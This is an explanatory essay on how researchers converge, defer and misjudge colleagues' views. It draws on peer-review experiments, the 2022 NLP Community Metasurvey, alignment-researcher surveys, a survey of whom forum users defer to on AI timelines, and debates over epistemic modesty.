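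Reviewers' scores did move closer together, perhaps because reviewers influenced one another. The spread of scores started at about 1.1 points and fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average stayed almost the same. For example, three reviewers who began at 2, 4 and 5 might end at about 2.3, 3.9 and 4.7.

### Why reviewers can converge without following the first speaker

At ICML 2020, reviewers' scores converged by about the same amount whether a reviewer who liked the paper or one who disliked it opened the discussion. Growing agreement among an AI company's researchers is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that an early speaker swayed them.

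Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence that they are right. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital care by Hofer and colleagues, in which discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other but no more with reviewers in other pairs. At machine-learning conferences, agreement within one committee may likewise be a poor guide to what another would decide. NeurIPS twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 25.9% of decisions in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

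Convergence can also hide useful disagreement. Boudreau argues in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that reviewers often differ because they have different expertise and notice different things. If the only reviewer who understands a proof gives the paper a 2 and then moves towards colleagues who gave it a 5, the final scores hide the most important information, which is that reviewer's initial score. Anyone who wants to count independent opinions should use the initial scores.

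Several features of peer review may have prevented a cascade at ICML. Reviewers recorded their own opinions before they saw anyone else's, a step that reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. They could read their colleagues' reasons, whereas people in the cascade model see only what others chose. They also used a six-point scale, which reveals more than a yes or no. The trial cannot show which of these features, if any, mattered, because both groups had all three.

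### The main caveats

A reviewer may have changed her mind between giving her initial score and opening the discussion, since by then she had read the other reviews and the authors' reply. This seems to have been a minor problem, because openers' final scores averaged about 3.9 in one group and 3.0 in the other, still on opposite sides of the initial mean of 3.5.

Stelmakh and colleagues also consider a subtler kind of herding, in which a critic who opens the discussion by admitting that the paper is better than she first thought may encourage others to be generous. This would explain why papers did slightly better when the lowest scorer was invited to open the discussion, but the difference is too uncertain to support the idea.

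The same reviewers and area chairs worked on several papers, so the outcomes were not fully independent. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 937 papers for which no reviewer received more than one invitation. The acceptance rate was 21% when the highest scorer was invited to open the discussion and 26% when the lowest scorer was (p = .079). The difference was again opposite to the predicted direction, so correlated outcomes are unlikely to have masked ordinary herding.

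Most of the papers in the trial were also not borderline by the end. After the discussions, area chairs classed 30% of them as borderline, compared with 18% of papers outside the trial. Some papers may have become clear during discussion, but the overall figures would understate an effect that occurs only in borderline cases. The trial compared only discussions opened by reviewers with extreme scores, and a reviewer with a moderate score might have a different effect. Finally, although participation was similar on average, the order of invitation could have changed who joined the discussion of particular papers.

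### Reviewers who saw only other people's scores

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested influence more directly, but in medicine. They recruited 277 faculty members (247 according to the abstract) at seven American medical schools to review 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer first scored a proposal from 1 to 8. Most then saw an invented range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The whole range was always above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again. Both groups could then change their scores.

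Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own in 47.1% of reviews, and all but one of these changes were towards the scores they had seen. The control group provided only 30 reviews, but none of its scores changed, which is enough to rule out that reviewers were just using a chance to revise. Most changes were of a single point, but the researchers calculated that only two of the six winning proposals would still have won under the revised scores. They used the initial scores to make the real awards.

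The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so they had little reason to fear disapproval. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore think the design mainly isolates informational influence, although people may conform out of habit even when nobody is watching. Deferring to several experts can be reasonable, so changing a score was not necessarily a mistake. But these reviewers saw no arguments, and the scores they followed contained no information about the proposals.

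Reviewers in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of publications and citations, changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men, although they had reported similar confidence beforehand. These comparisons adjust for career stage and other characteristics, but the experimenters could not assign reviewers' status or gender at random. They also had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so they could not tell whether prominent reviewers were stubborn or right to keep their scores.

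Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low scores only 24% of the time. This would hurt a bold proposal that divides reviewers, because its admirers would change their scores more often than its critics would. It made no detectable difference whether the supposed other reviewers were in the same discipline.

### When reviewers know the names

Reviewers may also defer to an author's reputation. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a trial at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and only one could see authors' names and affiliations. Most of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

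Seeing the authors' names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable review, its chance would rise to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. Average scores were nearly the same in the two groups, so knowing the names did not make reviewers more generous overall.

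The size of these effects is less certain than the random division suggests. Reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9) and favoured top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already knew and liked the author's work. Tomkins and colleagues also estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who could not see names, but the scores of two such reviewers of the same paper were only weakly correlated (0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such a noisy estimate would miss part of the difference in quality, and that part would be wrongly attributed to fame. The trial also ended before discussions began, so it did not measure the effect on acceptance.

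Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, studied the status of reviewers rather than authors. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions where reviewers either could or could not see one another's names. They then checked which reviewer's initial score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one.

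Only senior reviewers had the closest score on 50% of papers when names were visible in the discussion, compared with 40% when discussions were anonymous. Only junior reviewers had the closest score on 25% of papers with names and 29% without. The p-value for this shift towards senior reviewers was .04, which is not very strong evidence in a study that tested several outcomes. Senior reviewers posted less often when their names were visible, so their extra influence did not come from talking more. The senior researchers who oversaw the discussions could see all the names in both groups, so the difference probably arose from how reviewers responded to one another.

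Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to deference among AI researchers. Together with the ICML result, it suggests that a speaker's identity matters more than whether they speak first.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence on mutual influence comes mainly from records of ordinary reviewing. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after authors replied to reviewers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Reviewers were more likely to raise their scores if they had started low and the paper's other reviewers had started high.

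Kargaran and colleagues call this co-reviewer influence, but warn that their results are correlational. Area chairs often urge reviewers to reach a consensus, and all the reviewers of a paper can read the authors' replies. The direction of the changes also suggests that mutual influence was not the only cause. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of scores and lowered only 1%. If they had only been moving towards one another, high scorers should have lowered their scores much more often. Authors' replies are a likely reason for the difference, since authors argue for higher scores.

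Evidence on status from the same conference is also observational. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) reports that borderline papers from prestigious institutions did better than others with the same reviewer scores. In 2021, ICLR accepted 55.7% of borderline papers with an author from a top institution and 45.2% of those without one. This comparison does not adjust for scores, and 2021 was an unusual year. The overall unadjusted gap was only 1.7 to 3.2 points.

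Two large recent trials studied language models in peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model suggested improvements to reviewers' comments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a trial at ICML 2026 that compared stricter and looser rules on reviewers' use of language models. Neither trial was designed to test whether reviewers defer to status or follow one another.

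In his review of 52 published experiments, revised in January 2026, Boudreau finds that interventions in peer review often change how people behave but have little effect on their judgements. The ICML trial fits this pattern, since the invitations changed who spoke first but had no clear effect on which papers the conference accepted.

### From judging papers to judging AI risk

Herding should be less likely when people review a paper than when they form a view about AI risk. Reviewers all read the same document and write down an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The person who opens the discussion usually has no power over their careers. A new employee at an AI company may know what the chief executive thinks about catastrophe before she has considered the question herself, and she may own shares in the company. The ICML result is therefore weak evidence that employees won't herd in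 a meeting where the chief executive speaks first.

Even within peer review, results from one setting may not hold in another. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the evidence, describes reviewers' biases as highly sensitive to context. Peer review also differs from debate about AI strategy, because a conference has to accept or reject a paper within weeks, while researchers can disagree about strategy for years. And an acceptance rate doesn't measure whether anyone privately changed their mind.

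Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment may be a better guide to how opinions about AI spread, because researchers often hear a colleague's forecast without the reasoning behind it. Suppose a prominent researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and four colleagues each put it at 10%. Their average is 14%. If each colleague moves 5 percentage points towards her estimate and she doesn't change it, the average rises to 18%, even though nobody has produced any new evidence.

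## The 2022 survey of what language-AI researchers believe about each other

Conference reviewers can read one another's scores, but on most other questions researchers have to guess what their colleagues think from their papers, talks and online posts. A researcher who defers to the majority, or keeps quiet because she thinks she is in the minority, is responding to her guess rather than to her colleagues' actual opinions. In 2022 a group of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer, tested how accurate such guesses are in their own field.

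In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues report the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. They asked researchers whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements, and then what share of the field would agree. They took the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects only "what most people think most people think". If these guesses are wrong, a junior researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, and her colleagues may write pages defending a view that most of their readers already hold.

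### How the survey worked

In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The target group was the 6,323 people who had written at least two papers in the previous three years for the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. All the results below come from the 327 respondents who belonged to this group, about 5% of its members.

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of 32 statements. Michael and colleagues offered no neutral answer, but respondents could say that a statement was ill-posed or that they knew too little about it. The percentages exclude these responses, which made up less than 20% of the answers to each statement, and count weak agreement as agreement.

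Respondents then predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. To average these predictions, the researchers used the midpoint of each band, so a choice of 40–60% counted as 50%.

### Where the guesses went wrong

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
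| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% | +22 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% | −19 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
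| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |

Respondents misjudged each other's views most on scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Fewer than one in five agreed that existing techniques, given resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was that close to half would agree.

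Two-thirds of respondents agreed that most research in their own field was of dubious scientific value, about 19 percentage points more than they had predicted. This result is less damning than it sounds, because some may have meant that the work was unsound and others only that it was unimportant or might not hold up.

Respondents also chose the most likely source of the next decade's most influential advances. The top choice, at 33%, was better problem formulation and task design. Only 12% had predicted that it would come first, and respondents generally expected scaling to be the most popular answer.

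Respondents split fairly evenly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a priority for the field (58% agreed) and whether recent work was a significant step towards it (57%), and they correctly guessed that their colleagues were divided. Michael and colleagues hoped that publishing these figures would make this privately recognised controversy common knowledge, so that authors would stop taking either side for granted.

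### Company influence and the split between academia and industry

In the survey, 74% of respondents said that private firms had too much influence on the direction of the field, including 82% of those in academia and 58% of those in industry. The difference could arise because being paid by a company makes people less critical of the industry, or because critics of corporate influence are less likely to join a company.

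Either explanation could produce the whole gap. Suppose 1,000 researchers divide in roughly the survey's proportions, with 770 in academia and 230 in industry. If nobody ever changes their mind, and 41% of the researchers untroubled by company influence join a company but only 17% of the troubled ones do, then 82% of academics and 58% of industry researchers will be troubled. If both groups are instead equally likely to join, 82% of new employees start out troubled, and the same figures appear when three in ten of those troubled employees later change their minds.

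A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these two histories. That would require surveying the same people before and after they changed jobs. Employees may also object less than outsiders because they see how companies choose their research and find less wrong with it than outsiders imagine. The industry figure is also rough, because it comes from about 70 people, all of whom still publish, and company researchers who no longer publish may think differently. Even so, most of the industry respondents thought that firms had too much influence, so neither their pay nor their choice of employer had determined their answers.

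### The student-drinking study

The standard model for such misjudgements of a group's majority view is a 1993 study of pluralistic ignorance by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. They asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of the study's four parts, reports that the 132 students in the first part rated themselves on an 11-point scale as less comfortable than the average student. In the second, 242 students compared themselves with their friends, and the difference was similar. Most students cannot be less comfortable than the typical student, so many of them must have been wrong about the others or misreported their own feelings.

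Prentice and Miller used the other two parts to study what happens to people who think they are unusual. In the first, they followed students' attitudes over a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, but the women's did not. In the last part, 94 students gave their opinions of a ban on beer kegs. Those who felt that their opinions differed from their peers' were less willing to act on them and felt more alienated from the university.

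A student who sees her classmates drinking at a party may conclude that they approve of it, because she cannot see that many of them are uneasy. An NLP researcher may likewise conclude that her colleagues approve of publishing papers that report benchmark scores, unaware that 88% of them think the field does too much of this. The student's and the researcher's own behaviour gives others the same impression of them.

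But Michael and colleagues measured only what respondents believed about others in the field, and several things besides silence could have made those beliefs wrong. The survey did not ask whether respondents had kept their own views to themselves, or why. Among students, there is at least some sign of a social reward for fitting in. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) cite a finding that students who binge drank neither too often nor too seldom had closer relations with their peers. The NLP survey has no comparable evidence.

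### Loud voices online

A small group can seem large if it talks more than everyone else. Enthusiasts for scaling had a lot to talk about in 2022, when companies were announcing one large model after another, and 76% of respondents at least followed discussions on Twitter. Michael and colleagues suspect that this effect distorted several of the respondents' predictions about each other's views. For example, respondents predicted that about 51% of them would support the ACL's restrictions on circulating papers under anonymous review, but 63% did, perhaps because the policy's critics had been vocal online.

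A vocal minority can cause pluralistic ignorance without anyone hiding an opinion, since the quiet majority may just be busy or uninterested in arguing. Protecting dissenters would do little for people who were never afraid to speak, but publishing a poll could help whether or not fear is what keeps people quiet.

Respondents may have had mostly men's views in mind when they predicted what other researchers believed. Women were much more likely than men to think that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems (65%, compared with 42%), and the predictions were closer to the men's answers. A better test would compare the predictions of respondents who used Twitter for research with those of the 21% who rarely or never did. If online debate caused the errors, the second group should have guessed better, unless their colleagues passed on the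 same impression.

The press can have a similar effect on outsiders. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasts years of headlines about AI researchers who fear human extinction with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. However, a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. In the NLP survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

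### Who answered the survey

The respondents' predictions might have been accurate for the field even where they differed from the survey's results, because the sample may not have been representative. Respondents were predicting the views of everyone in the target group, and 95% of that group did not take part. People in academia made up 73% of the sample. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample and 26% of members. More respondents heard about the survey on Twitter (37%) than in any other way.

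For some questions, the makeup of the sample can explain only part of the error in respondents' predictions. More academics than industry researchers favored learning from other disciplines (85% compared with 68%), but even the industry figure is well above the predicted 53%. The predictions about company influence are harder to judge. Respondents underestimated agreement by more than 15 points, so their average prediction was below 59%, close to the level of agreement among industry respondents. But if half the field worked in industry, overall agreement would still be about 70%, so the job mix alone probably does not explain the gap.

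For 47% of the target group to agree on scaling when only 17% of respondents did, about 49% of the people who did not answer would have to agree, nearly three times the rate among respondents. That is possible when so few people respond, but it seems unlikely. Correcting for the excess of Americans might even widen the gap, because Americans were twice as likely as Europeans to think that language models could understand language (61% compared with 31%), and people who thought so were also more likely to believe in scaling. It is much less clear how researchers in Asia would have answered.

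### Guesses that drift towards 50%

People who don't know what their colleagues think may choose the middle band or spread their guesses across all five. Either way, their average guess will be near 50%, which makes unpopular views look overestimated and popular ones underestimated. Most of the table shows this pattern. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

A simple calculation shows how much ignorance it would take. Suppose that a share *u* of respondents had no idea, so that their guesses averaged 50%, and that everyone else picked the right band. On scaling, the right band was 0–20%, with a midpoint of 10%, so the average prediction would be

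10(1 − u) + 50u.

For this to equal 47%, *u* must be about 93%. It is also 93% for learning from other disciplines, and 63% for benchmarks. These shares are high but not absurd. Only 11% of respondents picked the right band for learning from other disciplines, fewer than random guessing would produce.

Respondents would have done better by choosing the middle band every time, which, judging from the published results, would have given an average error of about 16 points. The most accurate group, those who said they were "slightly confident" in their predictions, had an average error of 18.5 points, compared with 20.9 for the few who were completely confident. Predictions about scaling also varied widely, so the average of 47% does not mean that most researchers believed the field was evenly split. Many did not know, and someone unsure of her colleagues' views has less reason to keep quiet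 than someone convinced she is alone.

Drift cannot explain every error, though. When a view has 50% support, guesses that average 50% are correct. Half of respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions that experts build into a model, but the predictions were 12 to 19 points too low on both. The ranking of future advances is also hard to explain by guesswork, because people choosing at random among the four options would have put the eventual winner first about 25% of the time, not 12%.

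Researchers seem to have consistently misjudged their field as keener on scale, and less keen on linguistics and careful problem design, than it was. This is decent evidence of pluralistic ignorance about scaling, but the evidence is weaker for dubious science, where the average prediction of about 48% is what guessing alone would produce.

Later research supports both parts of this interpretation. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Some gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Their median answer was 25%, but when they guessed their peers' median, the typical guess was 50% and the average was about 44%. Others gave the year by which they thought the probability would reach 50%. Their median answer was 2050, and the typical guess of their peers' median was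 also 2050. The results may differ because a percentage scale has an obvious midpoint to choose when guessing, unlike a range of years.

By contrast, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report an error that drift toward the middle could not have caused. They surveyed 67 experts about the prospect of computers with subjective experience. On one question, the 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. With only 18 people, this is weak evidence that AI researchers generally make such errors.

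### Whether the majority was right about scaling

Michael and colleagues warned that a majority vote cannot settle the questions they asked, and scaling is a good example. Since 2022, companies have trained much larger language models, which now handle most of the tasks NLP researchers were then working on, such as translating, summarising and answering questions. The leading systems do this largely without the explicit linguistic structure that half of respondents thought some important problems would require. On the whole, the 17% who thought scaling could solve practically any important NLP problem have turned out to be closer to right than most of their colleagues would have expected.

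Advances since the survey have not proved the 17% right. The statement covered practically any important problem and allowed until the end of the century. It also specified existing techniques, but companies have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them, for example by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) between March 2023 and February 2024 took a similar middle position, expecting the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up version of current language models with some new tweaks. A smaller number thought it would need larger breakthroughs. The interviewees were concerned with AI safety, so their answers do not show how opinion among NLP researchers had changed.

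A researcher who learned the true figures in 2022 and deferred to the majority might therefore have become less accurate about scaling than if she had kept her mistaken impression that the field was evenly divided. It is also hard to tell whether NLP researchers behaved like the men at Princeton, whose attitudes moved towards an imagined norm. If belief in scaling has grown since 2022, some researchers may have followed what they thought their colleagues believed, but all of them have also seen much better models.

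### Alignment researchers' guesses about one another

AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), ran a similar survey in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the online forum LessWrong. The survey was anonymous, according to the post that launched it, AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*. Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X", then ones of the form "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X".

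They misjudged one another on several important questions:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that the community did.
- They generally thought that alignment research was compatible with making AI more capable, but expected others to see the two as incompatible.
- They overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as diligence and the ability to work with others.
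- They were more hopeful than they expected one another to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

Berg and colleagues compare these results to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. But on these questions, respondents as a group expected their colleagues to differ from them, which is closer to pluralistic ignorance.

The survey's format makes the size of the errors hard to judge. Suppose that 70% of researchers disagree with a statement and everybody knows it. Their own answers will split 70 to 30, but nearly all of them will say that the community as a whole doesn't believe it, so the two sets of answers will differ even though nobody has made a mistake. Errors about which side is the majority, like the one about AGI, are more convincing. People who expect AGI soon may talk about it more because they have more reason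 to think it urgent, which would make them seem more numerous than they are.

The same researchers accurately judged which kinds of alignment research their colleagues found promising. They put interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behaviour at the top, and theoretical work near the bottom. One possible reason is that alignment researchers mostly work on what they think is promising, so colleagues can infer their opinions from their projects. In NLP, where most researchers thought the field focused too much on benchmarks, published work was a worse guide to their opinions.

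Some of AE Studio's respondents complained in free-text answers that a few thought leaders had too much influence over the field. This could be a sign of deference, but a language model summarised those answers, and Berg and colleagues do not say how many people made the complaint.

The sample may again be part of the explanation. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a member of the survey team notes that respondents' predictions of the movement's priorities were closer to the results of a 2020 survey than their own answers were. Opinion may have changed since then, or the respondents may have been right about the movement but unrepresentative of it. The team member describes almost all of them as highly engaged.

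In 2026, people were still unsure what alignment researchers believed. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* invited readers of an effective altruism forum to vote on contested questions, such as whether current AIs can suffer, and put the same questions to 15 alignment researchers. The organisers ran the polls partly because people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about what the alignment community believed.

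## Whom people defer to on when advanced AI will arrive

Colleagues can get some idea of which work a researcher finds promising from her projects, but they learn little about where her AI timeline came from. Someone who says "2040" may have spent a year building a model, or may be repeating a friend. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, published in October 2022, Sam Clarke invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to. He suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when nearly everything they knew came from the same ten or so people.

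The 91 people who answered Clarke's survey were users of LessWrong or the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, another site where people discuss AI risk. They named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down the list. The results were similar when Clarke gave more points to first choices than to second and third choices.

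The five people may represent fewer than five independent lines of argument. Clarke and his co-author thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so they also counted the three as one cluster, together with Bio Anchors, Cotra's report estimating how much computing power advanced AI would need. A respondent who listed all three may therefore have been deferring to little more than one line of argument. Clarke and his co-author grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, and put Kokotajlo in a cluster of his own.

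Respondents relied less on large groups. Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts, ranked below all five individuals, as did surveys of AI researchers. One reader of the results approved, arguing that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and often give inconsistent answers.

Anyone could take the survey, so the results describe forum users who chose to answer and may not hold for other users, let alone for AI researchers in general. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person they named. Someone who named a less popular forecaster may have been deferring to Cotra indirectly, which would make her influence larger than the results suggest.

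The number who named themselves is harder to interpret, because having one's own view carries some prestige on these forums and the line between an independent impression and a borrowed one is vague. One forum user, who thought they had probably put "inside view" on the form, later suspected that they really had confusion, some strong intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They thought they had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates from others, even though they would have given both less weight if they had come across them fresh.

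### Counting one opinion five times

Suppose five people tell a newcomer that advanced AI will arrive in 2040, but four of them are copying the fifth. Her own impression is 2060, and she thinks everyone, including herself, is equally good at forecasting. If she treats all six dates as independent, she averages them and gets 2043. If she knew about the copying, she would average just 2040 and 2060 and get 2050.

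She would also be too confident. If each forecast is typically off by ten years, she would expect an average of six to be off by about four, but an average of two is typically off by about seven.

The mistake can be worse with probabilities. Suppose everyone started at even odds on whether AI will arrive by 2040, and each of the five now puts it at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they all relied on separate evidence, the newcomer should multiply their odds, as one comment on Clarke's post recommends for people with no evidence of their own. That gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But if four of them copied the fifth, she has heard only one person's evidence and should stop at 80%.

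People more often copy others only in part. Suppose one forecaster says 2040, and four colleagues have independent impressions of 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080. The average of the five is 2060. If each colleague then moves halfway towards the first forecaster, they report 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060, and the average falls to 2050. The first forecaster's opinion now has three-fifths of the weight in the average instead of one-fifth. The reports also span 20 years instead of 40, so the group seems to agree more than it does.

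A commenter on Clarke's post described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and they believed it because many smart people they trusted were saying so. When he asked a couple of those smart people, they said that others they knew had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The dozen people had therefore provided little more evidence than Hassabis alone. The commenter no longer remembered what the threshold was, but recalled that AI passed it about a year later, so Hassabis appears to have been right.

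### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis made an unusually strong case for deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally likely to be right. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed. An onlooker who knows only this should be 60% sure. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed about 10,000 trees, the onlooker would do better by splitting the difference each time than by siding with either of them. Adam knows as much as the onlooker about how reliable he and Beatrice are, so Lewis thinks Adam should split the difference too.

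Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already includes what he knows about leaves, so averaging it with Beatrice's view doesn't throw that knowledge away. If Adam then adjusted the average for the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice.

Lewis thinks people should usually defer to experts rather than split the difference with them, just as someone with a sundial who can see an atomic clock has no reason to average the two. He advises finding the people most likely to know, believing them if they agree with each other, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

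Lack of time is another reason to defer. A biologist deciding whether to retrain in AI safety, for example, may need an AI timeline this month. In a related debate, philosophers ask whether a rational person must regard her own standards of reasoning as among the best available to her. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that this is not required when people with limited abilities work together, as on a jury.

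Lewis's method is harder to apply to AI timelines than to oak trees, because it is unclear who the experts on timelines are. He raises a similar problem from the early 1940s, when specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. AI researchers know how the technology works, professional forecasters know more about prediction, and employees of AI companies have seen models that nobody else has. To decide which of these groups to trust, a person must first form some views about AI.

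### What is good for one person can be bad for the crowd

Lewis admits that a community in which everyone deferred would stop learning, because nobody would look for new evidence or ideas. But even when everyone keeps looking, deference can keep the group from making full use of what they find. A reader who commented on his essay described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight aloud, one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of the speaker's own observation and the average of the guesses so far. The more people defer to earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the cow's true weight.

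The rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are 100 people, each person's own observation is typically off by 100 kg, and the first speaker has nobody to defer to.

| Weight each speaker gives to the crowd | First speaker's share of the final average | Typical error of the final average | Independent guesses it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 kg | 100 |
| 50% | 11% | 15 kg | 42 |
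| 90% | 66% | 66 kg | 2.3 |

The first speaker's guess influences every later guess, both directly and through the guesses in between. If each speaker gives 90% weight to the earlier guesses and 10% to their own estimate, the final average mostly reflects the first speaker's opinion, even though all 100 people looked at the cow.

Yet deference helps each individual. With a weight of 50%, the last speaker's announced guess is typically off by about 51 kg, roughly half the error of her own observation. Her deference hurts the crowd only because she announces the blended number. She could instead announce her own observation and still rely on the average if she has to buy the cow.

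### Yudkowsky's objection and the problem of track records

Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general rule. He thinks people should reason about other people's minds as they reason about anything else, by predicting how accurate each person will be, checking the results and adjusting. His example is a disagreement with his colleague Anna Salamon over how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. She wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. He heard her out but instead spent two months helping to write a script, which failed when a group tried it. Since then he has been reluctant to disagree with Salamon once she has listened to his reasons.

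He also argues that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so an atheist who gave everyone equal weight would have to move most of the way towards belief. If she can refuse, she is already trusting her own judgement about when to defer. Lewis answers that not all believers count equally, since many got their belief from the same sources. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%.

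The economist Philip Trammell gives a better reply in *Ingroup Deference*. He thinks it reasonable in practice to trust people with good track records, but the people on the other side of a dispute usually believe that they, too, have kept track of who was right. Someone who trusts her own assessment of those records over theirs still has to explain why her judgment is better.

Some forecasters' track records on AI timelines can be compared. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic, but assuming that whatever they promised in six months would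 take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

This is some evidence for deferring to company leaders about the near future, and against relying on people with good general forecasting records. But 18 months of rapid progress is roughly a single test, and anyone inclined to expect fast progress, whether from insight, temperament or a need to raise money, would have scored well on it. Nearly all the forecasters also erred in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts would not have helped much.

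### Deferring to one's own group

Most of the people Clarke's respondents named belonged to the respondents' own community. Trammell used to think effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anyone else, because social movements that trust their own members too much become echo chambers. He reconsidered partly because the community seemed to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress.

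His argument starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people began with the same beliefs and respond correctly to evidence, and this is common knowledge between them, then it can't also be common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. Once they know they disagree, each treats the other's probability as evidence, and they adjust until they agree. A lasting public disagreement therefore can't come from a difference in information alone.

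Trammell counts it as evidence when someone knows an expert's view and still disagrees, but people often overlook this when they defend their own side. Yudkowsky thinks AI is much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than Mark Zuckerberg does, and Yudkowsky's admirers sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg's view because he has studied the arguments less. But Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky has thought about the problem for decades and is very worried, and he is still not persuaded. Trammell thinks Zuckerberg's disagreement is stronger evidence the more of an expert one takes Yudkowsky to be.

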